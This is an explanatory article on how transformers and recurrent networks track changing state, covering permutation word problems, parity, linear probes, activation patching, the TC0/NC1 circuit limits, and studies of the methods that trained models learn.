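# How language models track changing state and variable values

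## State, updates, and the methods used to find them inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many texts describe a changing situation, such as a chess game, a story in which people hand things to one another, or a computer program. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to work out the current situation from all the changes so far. Researchers call this state tracking, and they mostly study it on puzzles small enough that the right answer is certain.

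Take five variables, a to e, that start with the values 1 to 5, and three instructions: swap a and c, swap c and e, swap b and d.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After swapping a and c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After swapping c and e | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| After swapping b and d | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Each row is a state, or how things stand at a given point, which here means the value each variable holds. Each instruction is an update, an operation that changes the state. Finding the combined effect of a sequence of updates is called the word problem, a name from algebra, where a "word" is a sequence of elements to multiply together. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates it with a single light switch. The update 0 leaves the switch alone and 1 flips it, so the sequence 0011 reduces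 to 0 because the two flips cancel.

Their definition is hard to satisfy because it requires a solution for sequences of any length. Five variables allow ten different swaps, so there are a thousand possible sequences of three swaps, few enough for a network to memorise. There are 10^30 sequences of thirty swaps, which is too many to memorise, so the network needs a method that works on sequences it hasn't seen.

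### Cups, boxes and code

Tracking variables as their values are swapped is like tracking objects under shuffled cups. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, compare this shell game to a Python session whose lines swap the contents of variables, with occasional print statements that reveal part of the state. They avoid printing the whole state because a model could then ignore everything that came before. Merrill and colleagues find the same kind of shuffling when people trade coins and in chess, where they construct a board and fixed series of moves that rearrange five pieces in any desired way.

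Tracking objects in boxes is a more loosely related task. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1, which now holds the peach, the watch and the apple. "Remove the jar" names the object it affects, whereas "swap c and e" names only two places, so a reader who has lost track cannot tell which values moved. Repeating a swap undoes it, but an ordinary assignment in code, such as a = b, destroys the old value of a. The word problem covers such irreversible updates too, because its definition does not require updates to have an inverse.

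### Permutations, order and parity

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, and mathematicians call the set of all six S3. Five objects have 120, which form S5. Every swap is a permutation, and a series of swaps can produce any permutation. For instance, the three swaps above combine into the single permutation that turns 12345 into 34521. Researchers favour S5 as a test because many other tracking tasks can be converted into it, for reasons explained by circuit complexity theory.

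Order matters when permutations combine. If the swap of c and e comes before the swap of a and c, the example ends in 54123 instead of 34521, because both swaps touch c. The swap of b and d shares no variable with the others, so it can come anywhere in the sequence. Knowing which swaps occurred is therefore not enough to determine the final state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives another example. There, 42315 is the permutation that sends the first object to the fourth position, leaves the second where it is, and so on, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC, while applying the two permutations in the opposite order gives EBDAC.

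The swaps must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. For example, combining the second and third swaps into one permutation and then applying it to the result of the first gives the same final state.

A permutation's parity, meaning whether it is made of an even or an odd number of swaps, is much easier to track. Different series of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. The running example has three swaps, so it is odd whatever their order. Parities add when permutations are combined. For example, 42315 is a single swap and odd, 12534 takes two swaps and is even, and their combination is odd. Tracking parity is therefore the same problem as tracking the light switch. Knowing the parity rules out half of the candidates, 60 of the 120 in S5 or 3 of the 6 in S3, so a network can score above chance without tracking any individual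 object.

### Fixed depth and step-by-step memory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at each token position as a residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

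h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so that it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Information, once added, stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The attention output comes from several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It computes three smaller vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value, and compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

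A transformer could find the final value of e in the example by looking backwards. The variable e last changed in its swap with c, c had changed earlier in its swap with a, and a started with 1. One attention head can make one such lookup, but the result of the first lookup determines where the second should go, so the second has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers in a model is fixed, at 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), regardless of how many swaps the text contains.

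The same limit applies to a model that works forwards. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes state tracking as s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), where the new state depends on the previous state and the current input. Information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers, so s(t) has to sit in a higher layer than s(t−1), and each update moves the state further up until no layers are left. The paper also describes ways around this. If a task allows updates to be grouped, a network can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ n layers for n updates, or roughly ten for a thousand. A model can also write an intermediate state out as text, which then re-enters at the bottom layer as input.

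A recurrent network avoids the problem by design. It carries a memory forward and updates it at every token with the same weights, so the chain of computation grows with the input. In the linear variety, which Siems and colleagues study, the update has the form

H(i) = A(x(i)) H(i−1) + B(x(i)),

where H is the memory and the matrices A and B depend on the current token. Suppose H is a column with the numbers 1 to 5. For the instruction "swap a and c", A can be the matrix that exchanges the first and third entries, and B can be zero. Three instructions then take three multiplications and three thousand take three thousand, all in one layer, provided the network's design lets A take that form.

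Experiments support this contrast. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) presents a hybrid that feeds its final result for one token into its processing of the next. On sequences of S5 swaps eight times as long as those in training, the hybrid reached 97% accuracy and an ordinary transformer less than 1%. When the feedback came only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%, though accuracy on parity over 64 bits stayed at 99%. The transformer's difficulty seems to come partly from what it learns, not only from its depth. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learn tracking tasks fairly efficiently at one fixed length but tend to learn a separate solution for each length, whereas recurrent networks reuse one. Recurrence has a drawback in training, however, because a general recurrent network must process the tokens of a text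 in order, while a transformer processes them all at once.

### Linear probes

Researchers look at a model's internal vectors to find out how it reached an answer and whether it represented the intermediate states, because they can't tell from a correct answer alone.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from those vectors. For the swap example, one would run the model on several thousand random sequences, save the residual stream at the last token after some layer, and label each saved vector with the true final value of e. The probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and picks the value with the highest score. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on sequences it has not seen, that layer's output contains the value of e in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Li and colleagues trained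 one probe for the whole state and another for parity at every layer, because the depth at which each becomes readable is a clue to the model's algorithm.

The classifier, or probe, has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the final value itself from a vector that contained only a list of the three swaps. Its success would then not show that the model had tracked the value. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least complex probe that works, along with a control in which the same kind of probe learns randomly assigned labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones shows little beyond its own capacity. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the vector may contain the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

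### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector with one from another input to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, the clean input could be the sequence above, after which e holds 1. The corrupted input would begin with "swap a and b" instead of "swap a and c" but otherwise be the same, so that e ends up holding 3. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and saves its vectors, then runs it on the corrupted input but overwrites one vector, at one token and one layer, with the saved one. If the answer moves from 3 towards 1, that vector carried information the model used.

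Li and colleagues measure the shift using the gap between the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers. Suppose the gap is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The patch has restored (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 of the difference between the two runs. A score near 0 means the patch had almost no effect, and a score near 1 means it almost fully restored the clean answer.

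Copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If two heads both carry the effect of the first swap, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. If the answer needs two vectors jointly, restoring only one also changes nothing. A patch traces only the difference between the two inputs. These inputs differ only in the first swap, so the experiment can locate that swap's effect but doesn't show how the model handles "swap b and d".

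### Information that is present but unused

Probes often find information that a model doesn't use, so patching is needed to test whether the model uses it. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, including information that no later layer reads, and training can leave a network with information its task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. For one network, a probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with about 82% accuracy, the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of this tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

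How the probe is fitted can add to the problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary least-squares probe gives each principal direction in the vectors a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction along which the vectors hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight from a slight accidental correlation. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, using the birth years of well-known people. The least-squares probe decoded the year with about a quarter of the error of a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights. Yet when they transplanted the component along its direction from one person to another, the predicted decade came no closer to the second person's than with no intervention. Using the penalised probe's direction roughly halved that error. Some of the least-squares probe's accuracy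 must be overfitting, since they scored it on the same prompts they fitted it to, but the same pattern appeared in a small transformer for which they had every possible input up to the maximum length.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran the comparison on state tracking. Their models read a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. As expected, a probe read the written bit perfectly in every model, because the bit was the token on the page. The researchers then flipped the bit in the internal vector and left the text unchanged. In the swap example, this would mean that the text still shows e holding 1, the vector now encodes 3, and the next instruction swaps e and b. A model that computes from the vector should give b the value 3. A model trained to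 write the running state followed the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% when the edit was made along random directions of the vector. When the researchers kept the original edit and changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, which shows that the edit had altered the state the model computed from and had not merely pushed it towards a particular answer.

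## Why five shuffled objects are hard: the circuit-complexity limit on transformers

A transformer that traces swaps backwards, one lookup per layer, runs out of layers on long enough sequences, but this shows only that one method fails. To show that every method eventually fails, researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits, a much simpler kind of computing device whose limits theorists have studied for decades. Shallow circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can. If they could also solve the word problem for S5, they could solve a large class of problems that theorists generally believe they can't. Unless that belief is wrong, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the S5 word problem for sequences of every length.

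### TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and passes them through gates, each of which computes one bit from the inputs or from the results of earlier gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps the computation takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one per length, and a simple program must be able to construct them.

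TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Without the size limit, a circuit could store the answer for every possible input. Gates can have any number of inputs, and they include AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least some number k of their inputs are 1.

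Threshold gates can help compute the final position of the light switch, where 1 is a flip and 0 is no action. For every odd number k, one threshold gate checks whether there were at least k flips and another checks whether there were at least k + 1. If only the first condition is true, there were exactly k flips. An OR gate then combines the results for all odd values of k to give the switch's final position. A million updates need about two million gates, but the circuit's depth is four, the same as for ten updates.

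In NC1, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth may grow logarithmically with input length. A circuit of two-input gates with depth d can depend on at most 2^d input bits, so it needs at least logarithmic depth to use its whole input. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can add up the inputs of a threshold gate in logarithmic depth, but nobody knows whether NC1 contains any problems outside TC0.

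The S5 word problem is in NC1. Seven bits can encode any of the 120 permutations, so a small circuit with fourteen inputs can combine two of them. The pairwise grouping described earlier then takes about log₂ n rounds, each of the same fixed depth.

### A transformer as a circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and colleagues build on this result. The proof assumes logarithmic precision, where every number inside the network has about c × log₂ n bits on a text of n tokens, for some constant c. This is enough to give every position its own number. If the number of bits stayed fixed, an attention head could not average evenly over a very long text, because each token's weight of 1/n would round to zero. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, so on very long texts they have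 less precision than the theorem allows.

The proof works because each layer corresponds to a threshold circuit of constant depth. At each position, computing the query, key and value takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions on short numbers, and so does the MLP. Only the sums in the attention heads get larger as the text grows, since a head may have to add up n numbers, but threshold circuits can add n numbers of logarithmic length in constant depth. A 96-layer model therefore corresponds to a circuit 96 times as deep as the circuit for one layer, and this depth stays the same as the text grows and the circuit gets wider.

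Making the network wider doesn't help much. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its vectors grow polynomially with the length of the text, or if it receives polynomially many blank tokens to compute on. Common state-space models have the same limit, even though they are recurrent. A model can get past this limit by writing down its intermediate results.

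### How shuffling can compute AND

In 1986, David Barrington proved that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and any other problem in NC1 can be converted into it very simply. A constant-depth threshold circuit for S5 would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1, and TC0, the class these circuits define, would equal NC1.

Completeness also explains why researchers use S5 as the standard hard case. Any task with a finite number of possible states is in NC1, so it can be converted into tracking five objects. Some tasks are as hard as S5, including the version of chess tracking that Merrill and colleagues study, in which each move lists only the piece's starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.

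Shuffling can express logic if some of the shuffles depend on the input. In this example, the variables a to e start with the values 1 to 5, and the input is two bits, x and y. Rotating a, b and c moves a's value to b, b's to c and c's to a, which takes two swaps. The table shows four instructions and the state after each one when x and y are both true.

| Instruction | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
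| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| If x, rotate a, b, c | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| If y, rotate c, d, e | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| If x, reverse the rotation of a, b, c | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| If y, reverse the rotation of c, d, e | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If x is false, only the rotation of c, d and e and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is false, the rotation of a, b and c cancels with its reversal in the same way. The final state therefore differs from the starting state exactly when x AND y is true. Checking b is enough to tell, since it holds 5 in that case and 2 otherwise.

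Mathematicians call this pattern (do P, do Q, undo P, undo Q) a commutator. It has an effect only if the order of P and Q matters. Here the two rotations share the variable c, and their commutator is also a rotation of three variables, b, c and e, so we can use it to build another AND. We can replace "if x, rotate a, b, c" with a four-step sequence that rotates a, b and c only if two other bits are both true, renaming the variables to match. Adding an unconditional reverse rotation at the end turns a condition into its opposite, which gives NOT. With AND and NOT we can build OR, and therefore any circuit.

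Each level of AND makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes about 4^10, or a million, instructions. Depth log₂ n gives n² instructions, and a larger multiple of log₂ n gives a higher power of n, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length.

Two sets of three objects that share exactly one object need five objects in total. With four objects, the sets must share at least two. Rotating a, b, c, then rotating b, c, d, then undoing the two rotations in the same order swaps a with d and b with c. Four objects have only three such double swaps, and any two of them give the same result in either order, so their commutator does nothing. With three objects (S3), the trick stops working one level earlier. The commutator of "swap a and b" and "swap b and c" is a rotation of all three objects, and two rotations of the same three objects give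 the same result in either order, so the next commutator does nothing.

Smaller groups can still express a long AND if one of the two parts of the commutator at every level is a single conditional swap. In S3, for instance, the commutator of a swap and a rotation is another rotation. But each extra input then at least doubles the length of the sequence, so the conversion is no longer polynomial, and an AND of a hundred inputs would need more than 2^90 instructions.

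### Three objects need only two counts

S3 is easy because its six permutations reduce to two counts. Let the variables a, b and c start with 1, 2 and 3, and let "rotate" move a's value to b, b's value to c and c's value to a. Every permutation of three objects consists of zero, one or two rotations, followed by either nothing or a swap of a and b. For example, swapping b and c is the same as rotating once and then swapping a and b, and swapping a and c is the same as rotating twice and then swapping a and b.

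We can combine a long sequence by moving all the swaps of a and b to the end. When a swap moves past a later rotation, the rotation changes direction, because swapping and then rotating forwards gives the same result as rotating backwards and then swapping. A rotation therefore counts as positive if an even number of swaps came before it and as negative if an odd number did. The sum of these signed rotations, modulo 3, gives the net rotation. One swap is left at the end if the total number of swaps is odd.

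| Update | Rotations k | Swap of a and b? | Swaps before this update | Signed rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap b and c | 1 | yes | 0 | +1 |
| Rotate | 1 | no | 1 | −1 |
| Swap a and c | 2 | yes | 1 | −2 |
| Rotate | 1 | no | 2 | +1 |
| Swap a and b | 0 | yes | 2 | 0 |

The signed rotations add up to −1, which is the same as 2 modulo 3, and the three swaps reduce to one. Rotating 123 twice gives 231, and swapping a and b then gives 321. Applying the updates one by one gives 132, 213, 312, 231 and finally 321, which is the same answer.

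A threshold circuit can do both counts in constant depth. It first counts the swaps before each position in parallel, then adds up the signed rotations. A transformer can do the same with attention. According to *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), one layer is enough for parity, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text measures the number of flips and the MLP determines whether that number is odd. S3 needs a further round of the same kind, which uses the parity result to set the signs of the rotations.

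Groups that break down in this way, into pieces where order doesn't matter, are called solvable. S4 is also solvable, with the double swaps as an additional piece. Separating out parity from S5 leaves the 60 even permutations, which form the group A5. A5 doesn't break down any further, because rotations of three objects are all even and their commutators include more rotations of three objects.

### Building networks that track state

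The theorem still allows a transformer to track five objects if the number of layers grows with the length of the text, and it doesn't restrict easier tasks. Liu and colleagues show how to construct a transformer for each case. They study finite automata, which have a fixed number of possible states and a rule for how each input changes the state.

Their first construction handles every finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length. The vectors in the network represent updates instead of states. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and combines the two updates. In later layers it attends two, four, then eight positions back, so the stretch of text it covers doubles with each layer. For the three swaps "a and c", "c and e", "b and d", the last position holds the combined effect of the last two swaps after one layer and of all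 three after two. This method, called an associative scan, also keeps the network narrow, since the MLP's width grows only with the square of the number of states.

The second construction has constant depth and works for solvable automata. It uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that any finite automaton breaks down into simple parts, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes. A solvable automaton has only two kinds of part. One is a counter that returns to zero after reaching some number, such as the counts modulo 2 and 3 for S3. The other is a memory cell that keeps the last value written to it, which a head can imitate by attending only to the most recent write. The parts form a chain in which one part's state can affect how the next reads its input, as the parity did with the signs.

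The number of layers in the second construction doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it does grow with the number of states. The bound on the network's width grows far faster, as a double exponential, so the construction is more a proof that such networks exist than a practical design. Some automata can be simulated by much smaller networks. One example is tracking the position of someone who walks along a corridor and stays put when they bump into an end wall. Liu and colleagues need only two layers for this, however long the walk or the corridor. Roughly, the network finds the last time the walker reached an end wall and adds up the steps since then. In transformers trained on this task, they found heads that pick out those moments.

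The logarithmic construction had some weaknesses as a model of real transformers. It needed different weights for each input length, left out the residual stream, and relied on unusual ways of encoding positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed these restrictions. In their version, a block of eight layers runs about log₂ n times, followed by nine final layers, and the same weights work for every length. Much of the repeated block is there to work out which positions take part in the current round. If each round may have its own layers, with the round number built in, the total falls to

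4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

for n updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. A thousand updates take 45 layers and a million take 85. The attention in this construction is still idealised, because each head puts all its weight on the best-matching positions and none on the others.

### Is the assumption still open?

The limit on transformers depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. Merrill and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet proved any problem solvable in polynomial time to lie outside TC0. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument would fail, but that alone would not provide a transformer of fixed depth and width that tracks five objects.

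This assumption is worth checking because AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers results up to 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but no heading in the list mentions TC0 or NC1. A proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different came in November. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog, explains that this proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional, bit-based complexity classes. That month, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still listed the difference between TC0 and NC1 as an assumption, so whether they differ seems to have been an open question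 in late November 2026.

Widely used assumptions sometimes fail. For more than twenty years, researchers derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but are not necessarily false. The same would be true of the limit on transformers if someone showed that TC0 equals NC1.

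### Sequences of practical length

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, the theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, and every real model has a maximum input length. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem to real models, because the number of updates the logarithmic construction can handle grows exponentially with depth. By the formula above, 32 layers cover 64 updates, 80 layers cover about 262,000, and GPT-3's 96 layers cover about 4 million, far more than GPT-3 could process at once. (The introduction to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which is more than the paper's formula supports.) These figures assume one token per update. In ordinary text, "swap a and c" takes several tokens, but combining them takes only a few extra layers. So the theorem doesn't rule out an existing model that tracks five objects correctly through every text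 it can process.

Training also finds networks that do well at moderate lengths. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. Each network trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. In the best of 20 runs for each automaton, including those for A5 and S5, the network still got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same length. However, training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after it had risen.

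Merrill and Sabharwal measured how the reachable length depends on depth. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations from A5, up to 1,024 permutations long, and recorded the last position at which the best network of each size was still at least 95% accurate. If d is the number of layers and n is that position, the results lie close to the line

d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8.

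Doubling the length takes about five more layers in the trained networks and four in the construction. This similarity suggests that training finds something like an associative scan, though it doesn't show how the networks work. By the fitted line, a 24-layer network could handle roughly 310 permutations, for which the construction would use 41 layers. The trained networks need fewer layers at these lengths, but they also have an easier target, since up to 5% of their answers are allowed to be wrong.

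Width made much less difference. In networks with six layers, doubling the vector length added only about seven permutations. If the fitted line holds that far, which nobody has tested, a six-layer network would need vectors with around 2^49 entries to reach 310 permutations. This is expected if the network's depth, rather than its overall size, sets the limit.

The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a deep transformer from tracking a few hundred swaps. The remaining difficulty is training. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but a language model trained on ordinary text, which also uses its layers for many other purposes, may not learn them. Even a network trained only on state tracking may learn a method that works only on sequences like those it has seen.

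Liu and colleagues tested this on parity. Their transformers did worse when the share of flips moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors were concentrated on sequences whose number of flips had been rare in training. This fits a network that counts the flips and has learned separately whether each familiar count is odd. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that it covered every position used in the test, helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, kept 100% accuracy in all these tests. It also learned S5 reliably when the training data revealed the state at only a few positions, while the transformers often failed to find a good solution.

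## Transformers trained to compose permutations

Transformers can, in theory, compose permutations by grouping them in pairs, but training might teach them another method. Li and colleagues trained language models on the word problems of S3 and S5 and used linear probes and activation patching to find out which method they had learned. The models grouped permutations much as an associative scan does. Some also computed the parity separately in their early layers, and these models did worse on long sequences.

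### The training task

For each of the two groups, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations. They trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Each permutation was one token, and the model had to predict the current state at every position. Each sequence therefore contained 100 problems, ranging from trivial at the first position to hard at the last.

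Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers and 160 million parameters, already trained to predict ordinary text. The researchers also trained other sizes of Pythia and several sizes of GPT-2, an older model family from OpenAI. They repeated the training from random weights, and with up to 12 different orders of the same data.

### Four candidate methods

Li and colleagues first listed four methods that a transformer could use. Let a(t) be the permutation at position t, and let s(t) = a(1) a(2) … a(t) be the state after that permutation, with the permutations applied from left to right. Let h(t, l) be the permutation that the vector at position t represents after layer l. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own permutation, so h(t, 0) = a(t).

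The sequential method adds one permutation to the state in each layer:

h(t, l) = h(t−1, l−1) · h(t, l−1) if l = t − 1, and h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) otherwise.

Position 2 holds s(2) after the first layer, position 3 holds s(3) after the second, and so on. A 12-layer model would track the state only through the thirteenth permutation.

The parallel method finds all the states in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For S3, it can use the two counts described earlier, but no method with a fixed number of layers exists for S5 unless TC0 equals NC1.

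The associative method is the scan described earlier, with this rule for layer l:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1).

After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l permutations. Once that product covers the whole sequence up to t, later layers leave it unchanged.

The table shows this for eight swaps of the variables a to e. Each entry is the order that the swaps covered so far would produce from 12345.

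| Position | Swap | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | 32145 | 32145 | 32145 | 32145 |
| 2 | c and e | 12543 | 32541 | 32541 | 32541 |
| 3 | b and d | 14325 | 14523 | 34521 | 34521 |
| 4 | a and d | 42315 | 24315 | 24531 | 24531 |
| 5 | b and e | 15342 | 45312 | 23514 | 21534 |
| 6 | c and d | 12435 | 15432 | 25134 | 21354 |
| 7 | a and b | 21345 | 21435 | 54132 | 12354 |
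| 8 | c and e | 12543 | 21543 | 51234 | 12453 |

The final state at position 8 comes from these three rounds of products:

1. (a1 a2), (a3 a4), (a5 a6), (a7 a8) = 32541, 24315, 15432, 21543
2. (a1 a2 a3 a4), (a5 a6 a7 a8) = 24531, 51234
3. (a1 a2 a3 a4 a5 a6 a7 a8) = 12453

To combine 24531 with 51234 in the last round, we read 51234 as a list of places to look in 24531. The variable a gets the fifth entry, 1, b gets the first, 2, and c, d and e get the second, third and fourth, which are 4, 5 and 3. The result is 12453, which is also what we get by applying the eight swaps one by one. Seven rounds can combine 128 permutations, enough for the 100 in the training sequences.

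The parity-associative method divides the state into two parts. One is the parity ε, which the network can compute for every position within a few layers by counting odd permutations:

ε(t) = (parity of a(1) + … + parity of a(t)) mod 2.

The other part, κ, is whatever else is needed to identify the state. The network builds it up by a scan:

κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2^(l−1), l−1), κ(t, l−1)).

Li and colleagues left the operation "comp" vague because different models seem to represent κ in different ways. They knew of no earlier proposal for this method and included it because it helped explain what they found in trained models.

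### What each method predicts

With each layer, the number of states that a linear probe can read grows by one under the sequential method and doubles under the associative method.

The patching experiments used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. Li and colleagues patched positions 1 to t together after a given layer, which they called prefix patching. The patch restores the clean answer only if it covers the position that passes on the effect of the first permutation. In the table above, the first swap affects the answer at position 8 through positions 2 and 4, so the patch must cover the first two positions after layer 1, the first four after layer 2, and all eight after layer 3.

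| Method | States a probe can read after layer l | Positions a patch must cover after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the first l + 1 | the first l + 1 |
| Parallel | all, from some fixed layer on | only the first before that layer, all of them afterwards |
| Associative | the first 2^l | the first 2^l |
| Parity-associative | the first 2^l, but the parity of all states after a few layers | the first 2^l if the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity; otherwise all of them, once the model has computed the parity |

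The parity-associative method needs two cases because, after the first few layers, the last position holds the parity of the corrupted sequence. If the clean and corrupted answers differ in parity, patching earlier positions can correct κ but leaves the parity wrong. Averaged over many pairs of sequences, the patching results should therefore show a middle region where the clean answer is only partly restored.

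### Two mechanisms in the trained models

The patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative method and the other the parity-associative method. Both patterns appeared among models trained on S3 and among those trained on S5, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model showed. Probing and patching always pointed to the same method for a given model.

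In both types, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. The types differed in when the parity became readable. At around the second layer of a parity-associative S3 model, a probe assigned a probability of about 1/3 to the correct state, as expected if the vector contained only the parity, because three of the six states have each parity. Patching located the parity computation slightly later, at around layers 3 to 5. In the associative models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all, even when it could read the state. This is possible because a probe can tell six clusters of vectors apart even if no flat surface separates the three even clusters from the three odd ones.

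Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential method, which is not surprising for a 12-layer model, since one update per layer could not have produced correct answers at position 100. The absence of the parallel method in the S3 models is more informative, because a solution of constant depth exists for S3 and training did not find it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with another solvable group, which has 60 elements. Counting how often each element occurs narrows the answer to four candidates, and a more elaborate circuit of constant depth would identify it exactly. The small transformers in that study scored 1/4 on sequences of 128 elements, so they had learned to count and then guessed among the four candidates.

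Attention patterns gave further evidence for the two types. In the early layers of the parity-associative models, some heads attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, which a network has to count to find the parity. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The top two heads scored 90% and 86% in an S3 model and 84% and 81% in an S5 model. No head in the associative models they scored exceeded 6%. The parity heads in the parity-associative models can specialise in part of a sequence, with one responding to odd permutations near the middle and another to those near the end.

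In the associative models, the strongest attention links roughly formed a tree, with later layers reaching further back, as in a scan. Some links were redundant or crossed each other. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap because the model has to predict the state at every position, not only the last.

### The triangular prism

Li and colleagues plotted the vectors from the last layers of S3 models to see what the parity-associative models store besides parity. The six states formed the corners of a triangular prism, with the three even states on one triangular face and the three odd states on the other. Each even state was directly opposite an odd one, so the states also formed three pairs.

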